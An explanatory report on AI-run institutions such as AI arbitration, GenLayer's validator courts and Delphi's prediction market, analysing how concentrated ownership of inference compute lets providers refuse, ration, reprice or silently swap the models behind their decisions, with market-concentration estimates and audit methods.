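# Compute concentration and the capture of AI-run institutions: caps on a provider's share of inference

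## What is an AI-run institution, and what does it depend on?

An AI-run institution is an organisation in which AI models, rather than people, make all or most of the recurring decisions, such as which grant applications to fund, who is at fault for a late delivery, or which side of a betting market has won. The clearest examples date from 2026. Unlike a committee of people, these institutions need someone to run a model on a computer for every decision, and the computer usually belongs to somebody else.

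Training produces a model, and inference runs the trained model to produce an answer or an action. Both use compute, meaning computing capacity, which here is mainly specialised AI chips. A compute provider operates the machines on which inference runs. Entities under the same control, such as two subsidiaries of one parent, count as one provider. The model developer trains the model and may or may not own the machines that run it.

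Capture means that an outside party gains lasting power over an institution's decisions, against the institution's own purposes or rules. For example, a provider has captured a grant-maker if it can make the grant-maker turn down the provider's competitors year after year, even if nobody notices. An afternoon's outage of the provider's machines is not capture, because it gives the provider no lasting power over decisions.

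One possible protection is a rule that no single provider may supply more than a stated fraction of an institution's inference. No law appears to impose such a limit, and the nearest experience comes from blockchains, payments and media regulation. These analogies can suggest how a limit on AI providers might work or fail, but they don't prove anything about AI.

AI control over an institution comes in degrees. A model may only summarise papers for a human board, which still debates and votes. It may draft the decision for a person to sign, and the degree of AI control then depends largely on how often that person changes the draft. In some arrangements, the model's decision stands unless someone complains to a human. In the most automated ones, a program releases the money or closes the case based on the model's output, and no person has to act. An organisation can drift towards automation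 without changing its rules, since a reviewer who approves every draft has in practice handed over the decision.

### Three cases in late 2026

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, offers arbitration in which an AI model drafts the award. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the association launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes decided without a hearing, after training the model on more than 1,500 annotated awards from past cases. It now takes commercial cases as well. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties file their documents and correct the model's summaries of them, the model analyses the key issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises the draft and issues it.

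The model has a larger role than the association suggests when it insists that only the human decides. The parties never see the model's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so the arbitrator is the main safeguard against an error in either. Mondaq reports that the AI also selects the arbitrator from the association's roster. Even so, this is not an AI-run institution in the sense used here. Both parties must opt in, and if either declines, the case returns to the association's ordinary human procedure. The association could presumably use the same procedure if the model became unavailable. Take-up was slow at first. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report, notes that the system had not produced its first award as of March 2026. The American Arbitration Association now advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent, but does not give the number of cases behind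 the figure.

GenLayer is far more automated. It is a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many separately operated computers, whose operators (the validators) must agree on each new entry. On most blockchains, validators agree by repeating the same calculation, but GenLayer's validators each consult a language model and then vote. As GenLayer describes the process, a result stands if a majority agrees, but anyone may appeal within a set window, which sends the case to a new and larger set of validators. The result is irreversible after the last round. An appeal therefore brings in more models, and no stage requires a human judge.

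In July 2026 a consortium of 27 companies under the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, a standard for settling disputes between AI agents that trade on people's behalf (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026). Forbes Croatia's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* describes a court that operates without human involvement and is meant for small cases. Albert Castellana, who heads the company that developed the GenLayer blockchain, gives the example of a $10,000 dispute, which he says is too small to justify a lawyer, and says a ruling might cost a few cents. Use is limited so far. One customer, Collective Memory, is a social platform that pays users for photographs and videos and uses GenLayer when someone disputes an image.

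Delphi, a market in which people bet on the outcome of events, opened on the Gensyn network in April 2026. According to CryptoNinjas' *Gensyn Mainnet Goes Live as Delphi AI Markets Launch* (2026), AI models settle the bets, with no human referee. The project's own disclosure, Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, acknowledges a problem that affects every institution of this kind. The same model with the same input can give different outputs on different hardware, and ordinarily nobody can prove that a result came from the claimed model. Gensyn addresses this with software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on any supported hardware, and with a receipt that lets anyone re-run the decision. The receipt can expose a falsified decision after the fact, but it doesn't help if the machines are switched off.

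### One grant application, from request to record

Suppose a foundation hands its grant-making to GenLayer's validators. The foundation is invented, but GenLayer has this use in mind and lists "Is this grant proposal aligned with our mission?" among its sample questions.

The foundation writes the question, its mission statement and a payment rule into a contract, which on a blockchain is a program that executes itself. An applicant submits a proposal. The network queues it, and one validator acts as leader. Most of the next steps happen off the blockchain, on equipment chosen by the validator's operator. According to GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration*, a manual for operators, each operator keeps a list of models and suppliers, with an access key for each supplier, and a short script picks from the list. The default script tries the eligible models in arbitrary order. An alternative script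 follows the operator's ranking, for instance DeepSeek V3.2 first and Claude Haiku 4.5 further down. If a supplier's servers return an overload error, the script moves on to the next. Operators can also run an open model on their own hardware, an option that GenLayer's *Run a Validator* lists first.

Suppose the script picks DeepSeek through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models through a single key. OpenRouter passes the application to a company that hosts the model, and that company's chips compute an answer. The answer returns through OpenRouter to the leader, who proposes to the network that the project be funded. The other validators then run the application through their own models and compare the results with the leader's. Two models rarely word an answer identically, so the comparison may also need a language model, and a single vote can require more than one round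 of inference. The validators submit their votes in encrypted form and reveal them afterwards. If a majority agrees and nobody appeals, the contract pays the applicant.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The proposal enters the queue under the contract's question and rules | The foundation, as author of the contract |
| Routing | A script picks a model and a supplier | The validator's operator, and any intermediary such as OpenRouter |
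| Model | The trained model turns the proposal into an answer | The model developer |
| Machine | Chips carry out the computation | The compute provider |
| Vote | Validators compare answers and vote | The operators, who may need a model and a machine again |
| Record | The ledger stores the result and the contract pays | The network's protocol, and whoever can change it |

The foundation provides the money but controls little beyond the wording of the question, and it cannot easily find out who controls the rest. Outsiders do not know which model a validator will use. GenLayer treats this as a security feature, because an applicant trying to trick the models with a cleverly worded proposal cannot tell which models will read it. But the same secrecy prevents the foundation from seeing whether five validators rely on five compute providers or on one.

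This matters because of the argument for having a panel in the first place. GenLayer appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each juror is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and the jurors' errors are independent, then a majority of three or more (taking an odd number) is right more often than any single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. For five jurors who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the probability of a correct majority is

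10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If all five validators use the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure falls back to 0.80. If they use five different models on one company's machines, their mistakes may still be independent as long as the company doesn't interfere, and the panel then works as the theorem describes. But the panel no longer protects against the company itself, which is in a position to interfere with all five votes at once.

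Validators have some reason to choose the same suppliers. They face the same prices, the manual tells them that cheaper models lower their costs, and several suppliers offer them free credits. One supplier, Aleph Cloud, is also a validator, according to GenLayer's announcement for its test network. A firm in that position casts its own vote while running the machines behind some of the other validators. However, the software comes with settings for ten suppliers, and its fallback lists make switching easy. How widely validators actually spread their business has to be measured, because the design alone does not determine it.

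### The layers beneath a decision

Concentration can occur at several layers of the supply chain, and variety at one layer can hide concentration at another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a supply chain in which a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits. Data centres house the chips by the thousand and draw large amounts of power. Cloud companies rent out this capacity, in buildings they own or lease. Model developers supply the models that run on it, and routing services direct each request to a model and a host. A single company can occupy most of these layers. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, rents out computing and trains the Gemini models.

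A panel might therefore use models from five developers, under five separate accounts, and still run entirely in one cloud company's buildings. Or it might use five clouds that all buy from one chip designer. These arrangements expose the panel to different risks. A chip designer can refuse to sell more chips, but it ordinarily has no influence over the computations on chips it has already sold. The operator of the machines does, so the operator's share of inference deserves separate attention from the chip designer's share of sales.

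*A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, an essay by an independent researcher, proposes grading this exposure at four layers (compute, models, data and tooling) by who can change the system without the institution's consent and who can cut off access. An institution has "genuine" control if it owns the hardware, the data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Its control is "conditional" if it runs a model on its own hardware under a licence that the developer can revoke, and "dependent" if it buys answers over the internet. The institution's overall grade is its worst grade at any layer. An institution that switches to an open model on rented Amazon servers, for instance, may have two outside parties to worry about instead of one.

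The essay claims that most organisations are dependent or conditional at every layer, but presents no survey to support this. Its weakest-link rule is sound for an institution that relies on one model from one supplier, since a failure anywhere stops the decision. The rule fits a panel less well, because a panel consists of many such chains side by side and breaking one affects only one vote. For GenLayer's validators, the number who share the same link matters more than the worst grade.

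### Why inference matters more than training here

An AI-run institution depends on inference for as long as it operates, because every decision requires it. The need grows with the institution's caseload, and a panel multiplies it. Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, as Sastry and colleagues explain, but an institution that only uses a model can continue without further training, because the trained weights are a file that anyone who holds it can keep using. If all training stopped tomorrow, the foundation could still judge applications with the models it has, whereas if inference stopped, the next application would sit in the queue.

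An institution can reduce this dependence by owning its machines and holding the weights of its models. It would still need replacement chips, and *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience* concedes that for some work the leading commercial models will be better than anything an institution can run itself. Many of those models are available only on machines the developer has approved, so an institution that wants to use them may have to rely on hardware it doesn't own.

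In its strongest form, the worry is that whoever runs the machines of an AI-run institution controls the institution in practice. Its constitution may provide for appeals, secret ballots and a rotating leader, but each vote is a computation, and the computer's operator can refuse to run it or can alter the result.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good instrument for governing AI partly because it is excludable. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Sastry and colleagues are writing about public policy, and they list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute. But the same property that lets a government deny chips to a reckless developer also lets a cloud company deny them to a customer.

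The fear that control of AI could become control of everything else is older still. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, quotes a 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI warned Elon Musk against a company structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. Drawing on constitutional history, the essay argues that power must be divided and that the powerful must have reason to keep the limits on it. GenLayer's panel divides power in this sense, but a single provider serving most of the panel would undo that division even if no rules changed.

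Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, sees the power as already united, because the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and revises the rules of access. "Owns" is too strong, since Stanger herself mentions a laboratory that has committed $250 billion to purchases from a single cloud provider. Such a laboratory has power over its customers but depends on the cloud provider. Hardware is also not the only source of dependence. Stanger points out that a vendor still controls an AI agent running on a person's own computer if the vendor can revise the agent's permissions. By the same reasoning, an institution that bought its own machines would be free of the compute provider but would still depend on the model developer, if the developer kept the right to change or withdraw the model.

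## How concentrated is the computing capacity that runs AI?

An institution that rents its machines can reduce its dependence on any one provider by spreading its inference over several. That is possible only if several companies own large numbers of AI chips, and few do. The five largest hyperscalers (companies with very large fleets of data centres) are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Together they owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to some 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent.

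Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### How the estimates work

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, and then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute and has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half between the companies, and adjusts the split where it fits badly with a company's total capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11 to 13 per cent, because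 the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia's chips took up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom.

Hyperscalers also pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by that factor. It is easier to tell who owns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, since neither company appears to have delivered any to outside buyers before 2026.

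CoreWeave's revenue provides a good check on Epoch AI's estimate of its computing capacity. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. From the electrical capacity the company publishes, Epoch AI infers that it was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that at typical rental prices its fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Estimates for Google and Amazon are harder to check because their capital spending includes both chips they design and chips they buy and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

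The estimates leave out Nvidia's unsold stock and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design in-house. The Chinese share also excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates separately that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, which could raise the Chinese share from about 5 per cent to as much as 13 per cent. The figures cover all chips sold, including some that still lacked a building or a power supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

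The trend is probably more reliable than the level. When Epoch AI announced the dataset in its newsletter, it put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. That is several points below the 71 per cent figure, but the rise over two years is nearly the same.

The H100-equivalent measures raw speed, and Epoch AI notes that it is most accurate for training. Other work can depend more on a chip's memory, so a company's share of H100-equivalents may differ from its share of inference capacity. The ownership data also end with 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, quarterly sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies sales of about 13 million that year. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times as high, they will add some 33 million, and the ownership figures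 would then omit most of the AI compute that exists today.

### Owners and users

AI developers often run their models on chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used.

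| Developer | Compute in use, median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

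The ranges are widest for Google and Meta because neither company discloses how many of its chips its AI laboratory uses. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, whose outside customers include Anthropic. Meta has no cloud business but uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which fits Epoch AI's earlier judgement that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Smaller developers, image and video models, biology and robotics presumably account for much of the rest.

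Rental arrangements can involve several companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl reportedly own the site, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI uses them. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Microsoft was almost certainly the customer that accounted for 45 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. An institution that adds CoreWeave as a supplier to depend less on Microsoft may therefore already have been using CoreWeave's machines through Microsoft.

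Some developers rent computing capacity from direct competitors. Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers, although its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI develops the rival Grok models.

### Two ways to measure concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties whose combined share is enough to control a system. In the examples below, control requires more than half.

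The two measures can rank markets differently. If one company has 51 per cent of a market and 49 others have 1 per cent each, the HHI is 51² + 49 = 2,650 and the Nakamoto coefficient is 1. A market of three equal companies has a higher HHI, about 3,333, but its Nakamoto coefficient is 2 because no single company has a majority. The Nakamoto coefficient better reflects the worry about capture, but it is crude, because it is 1 whether the largest company has 51 per cent or 99.

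Both measures also depend on the layer. Suppose a grant-making panel has five validators, each with one vote and a model from a different developer. At the model layer every developer has 20 per cent, so the HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000 and the coefficient is 3. If three of the models run on Amazon's machines, one on Google's and one on Microsoft's, the shares at the machine layer are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the HHI is 4,400 and the coefficient is 1. This split could easily happen by accident because, as Epoch AI notes, the large clouds all host models from several developers. If all the machines contain Nvidia chips, the HHI at the chip layer is 10,000.

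A rough version of the same calculation is possible for chip owners worldwide. Epoch AI's estimates, as reproduced on longform.social, put Microsoft at just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon at about 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. With Google's 5 million and a world total of 20 million, the squares of these five companies' percentage shares add up to about 1,240. The other owners add at most about 120 if none is larger than CoreWeave.

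Revenue is the usual measure of a cloud company's market share. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that give Amazon 26 per cent of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre, AWS perd* (2026) reports that the next largest are Oracle and Alibaba with 4 per cent each, SpaceX with 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2 each. AI-specific services make up only about a third of this market, so these shares are an indirect guide to AI.

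| Layer | Largest shares | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, compute sold by end of 2025 | Nvidia about 65%, Google about 19% | about 4,700 | 1 |
| Chip owners, end of 2025 | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 12% | 1,240–1,360 | 3 |
| Cloud companies, revenue in Q3 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 1,350 | 3 |
| Model developers, compute in use at end of 2025 | OpenAI 11%, Google DeepMind 10%, Anthropic 7% | unknown | probably more than 5 |

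Three companies hold a majority of the computing capacity. The HHI of about 1,300 still sounds fairly competitive because eight companies of equal size would produce the same figure. The same three companies also lead the cloud market. Google appears in every row of the table, so treating the layers separately understates its position.

These are world averages, and a particular institution's purchasing may be much more or less concentrated. An institution could buy everything from one small provider in a competitive market, or divide its work evenly among five providers in a concentrated one. Market concentration mainly affects how hard it is to find additional providers.

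### How much of this is inference?

Chip ownership is only a proxy for inference, because the same chip can train a model one week and answer requests the next. Epoch AI's best figure is for OpenAI, which split its compute about evenly between inference and research (including training) in 2025, after devoting more to research in 2024. Half of OpenAI's fleet would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 per cent of the AI compute running worldwide at the time. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, so it probably ran less inference than OpenAI.

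Developers do not always run this inference themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services, which brought in perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on a fleet that may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's. The developer may have no operational control over these machines. An institution that buys Claude through Amazon therefore has Amazon as its compute provider.

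These estimates cover two developers in one year and draw heavily on press reports about revenue. They don't show what share of the world's inference each provider handles. Chip counts may also be a poor guide to how fast inference is growing. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

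### Why compute concentrates

AI data centres are expensive. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts the capital spending of the five hyperscalers and SpaceX at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Even CoreWeave, which is much smaller than any of the five, planned to invest $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, six times its 2025 revenue.

Owners must then keep the chips busy. In its check on CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumed that the newer Nvidia chips rent for $3 an hour and are in use 80 per cent of the time. On those assumptions, a chip earns about $21,000 a year, so one that costs $30,000 to $40,000 pays for itself in about two years, leaving aside electricity, buildings and staff. At 40 per cent use, it takes twice as long. A company with several uses for its chips, such as Google with its cloud business, AI laboratory and advertising business,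 probably finds it easier to fill the idle hours.

Large customers reserve computing capacity in advance through long contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long terms, and Meta has signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031. A small institution looking for a second provider competes for the capacity that these customers leave. But long contracts also help newer providers such as CoreWeave, which would presumably struggle to finance its chips without them.

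In-house chips give the largest companies a further advantage. Google's own TPUs make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm cited by Epoch AI, estimates that the TPUv7 costs 44 per cent less per chip-hour to own and run than Nvidia's comparable GB200. A neocloud that buys from Nvidia has no similar way to cut its costs.

### What works against concentration

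Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, let any company with suitable machines offer inference. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best of them trailed the leading closed models in quality by about four months in the first half of 2026. However, an open model spreads inference only if people run it in different places, and the hyperscalers host open models too.

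Neoclouds are growing quickly. They had 5 per cent of the cloud market in early 2026 and a substantially larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). By the second quarter, nine of them ranked among the 40 largest cloud providers, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Nvidia, the dominant company at the chip layer, has supported this competition among owners of computing capacity, partly by investing in neoclouds, because it does not want a few powerful buyers to dominate its market.

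Model developers have also begun to buy their own machines. In its filing for a stock-market listing, quoted by Klein, Anthropic says it is developing its own data-centre infrastructure partly to depend less on cloud providers. It will still lease buildings and pay specialists to manage them. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs produced in 2026. These sales weaken Nvidia's hold on chip design, and SemiAnalysis describes Google as Nvidia's most threatening new competitor. The sales also make Google a supplier to developers that had hoped to become more independent.

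### Will the hyperscalers' share keep rising?

The increase of eight points in two years is the first reason to expect a further rise. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* reports that hyperscale operators had 48 per cent of all data-centre capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, and that Synergy forecasts 67 per cent by 2031. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 58 per cent of hyperscale capacity, according to CIO Dive. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, says many of the newcomers will find it hard to make a profit, and he expects consolidation.

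Cloud revenue has recently become slightly less concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61 to 63 per cent between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. A year later, it had fallen back to about 61 per cent. Over that last year, Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. Nvidia's sales also shifted slightly away from the hyperscalers, as other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. The hyperscalers may also be approaching a financial limit. A June 2026 projection on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed their combined capital spending exceeding their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow more or draw down savings.

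Synergy attributes the expected rise to AI-driven building by the hyperscalers, which have almost 800 data centres in the pipeline. But its forecast covers ordinary computing as well as AI, so it is only indirect evidence about who will own the AI chips. The cloud figures are more recent, but they measure revenue rather than capacity, and a two-point fall is small when each company's share is a rounded estimate. On this evidence, the five companies' share of AI compute could rise or fall.

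The developers' share seems more likely to rise. In a calculation that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. Growth at that rate would soon require the whole industry to expand faster than it can probably afford. But if the two developers also own more of the machines they use, the hyperscalers' share could fall while inference becomes more concentrated. An institution that now depends on Anthropic for the model and Amazon for the machine would then depend on Anthropic for both.

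## What can a compute provider do to an institution that runs on its machines?

A compute provider can refuse to run an institution's decisions, charge more for them, run them on a different model, read them or change them. In a few networks, it also earns votes by supplying compute. There is good evidence of refusals and unannounced model changes. There is much less evidence that a provider has tampered with a particular customer's decisions, partly because tampering would be hard to notice.

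Several of the documented cases involve model developers rather than machine owners. They are still informative because a developer that serves its own model can also cut off a customer.

### Refusing or rationing service

A provider can refuse service by closing the customer's account or revoking its access key, and the next request returns an error. The institution notices within minutes. The damage depends on how quickly another supplier will accept the institution as a customer.

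Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting the social network Parler on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. It gave Parler about a day's notice and said that Parler had failed to remove posts inciting violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and the site did not return until mid-February, with a new host. Many companies sell the ordinary web hosting that Parler needed, but it had trouble finding one that wanted its business. A count of the suppliers in a market can therefore overstate how many would accept a controversial customer.

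Commercial rivalry can also lead a supplier to refuse service. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude models for the coding tool Windsurf, whose chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf kept some access through other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough for all its users. An AI-run institution could face similar treatment if, for example, it funded a supplier's competitors.

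Rationing is harder to recognise than refusal because it causes slow answers and overload errors, which also occur when a provider is busy. GenLayer's fallback lists would keep decisions going, so a validator's operator might never ask why the first provider on the list was so often overloaded.

A government can also force a provider to refuse service. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the US government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it shut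 off the models for everyone worldwide.

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which normally restrict transfers of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says they had never before been applied to the mere use of a model. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the White House described the ban as a last resort. The models returned on 1 July, Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

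An institution that depended on either model lost it for almost three weeks, even if it was American and had done nothing wrong. Spreading inference over several American providers gives little protection against such an order, since the same government has authority over all of them. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American AI.

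Governments can also cause rationing. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An institution outside that group would have had to keep using an older model while the vetted organisations could use the new ones.

### Raising prices or changing terms

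An institution will generally accept a price rise that costs less than moving to another provider. Suppose the grant-making foundation spends $10,000 a month on inference, and moving would cost $60,000 in testing and rewriting. If it plans two years ahead and rivals still charge the old price, the provider can raise the monthly bill by up to $60,000 ÷ 24 = $2,500 before leaving becomes cheaper. GenLayer's validators are less exposed because they can switch suppliers just by editing a list.

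A provider can also charge some customers more than others by changing what a subscription covers. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions, but let its own coding tool keep using them. People using the outside tools could still pay by the amount of text processed, which costs heavy users more than a subscription.

An institution would notice either change in its bill, if the bill is accurate. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which resell access to many developers' models. It compared the gateways' charges with the amount of text sent and received, and found that some charges deviated from the published prices.

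Terms of use can matter more than price because they limit what a customer may do with a model. In early 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to remove certain usage restrictions from its models, and contract talks broke down, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* recounts. Anthropic refused to let its products be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic* reports the government's position that it should be able to use the tool in any way it considers lawful. The administration also accused the company of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

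The government went far beyond ending the contract. On 27 February and 3 March, the president and the secretary of war designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, as set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

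Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, calling them illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. In August she blocked the designation permanently. In the separate Washington case, an appeals panel declined in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the panel's reasoning that the financial harm to one company weighed less than the harm of having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI. After Lin's August ruling, a Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic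 remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

A customer with enough power can therefore retaliate against a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it still has to replace that supplier. By June the department had completed roughly two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, and it planned to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. That deadline is seven months after the ban, although the department may have been able to move faster in an emergency.

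### Quietly serving a different model

A provider can save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed version of the same model, under the original name. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, note that pressure to answer quickly gives providers another reason to do this. The institution still receives fluent answers, though it might eventually notice that its decisions have become a little worse.

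If three of the five validators in the earlier jury example share a provider, and that provider substitutes a model that is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance of a correct majority falls from about 94 to about 82 per cent. The panel would then be only slightly more reliable than one good model, although the institution would be paying for five.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for such changes. It works on open-weight models, because the auditor needs a genuine copy to compare with. The auditor sends the same prompts to the genuine copy and to the commercial service, and measures how often two answers have the same character in the same position. If *S*₁ is the average similarity among the genuine answers, *S*₂ the average among the service's answers and *S*₁₂ the average between the two groups, the distance is

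*S*₁ + *S*₂ − 2*S*₁₂.

The test compares two groups of answers, and its statistic is close to zero if both come from the same model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models from Meta offered by one of nine companies. The basic audit used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both standard levels of numerical precision.

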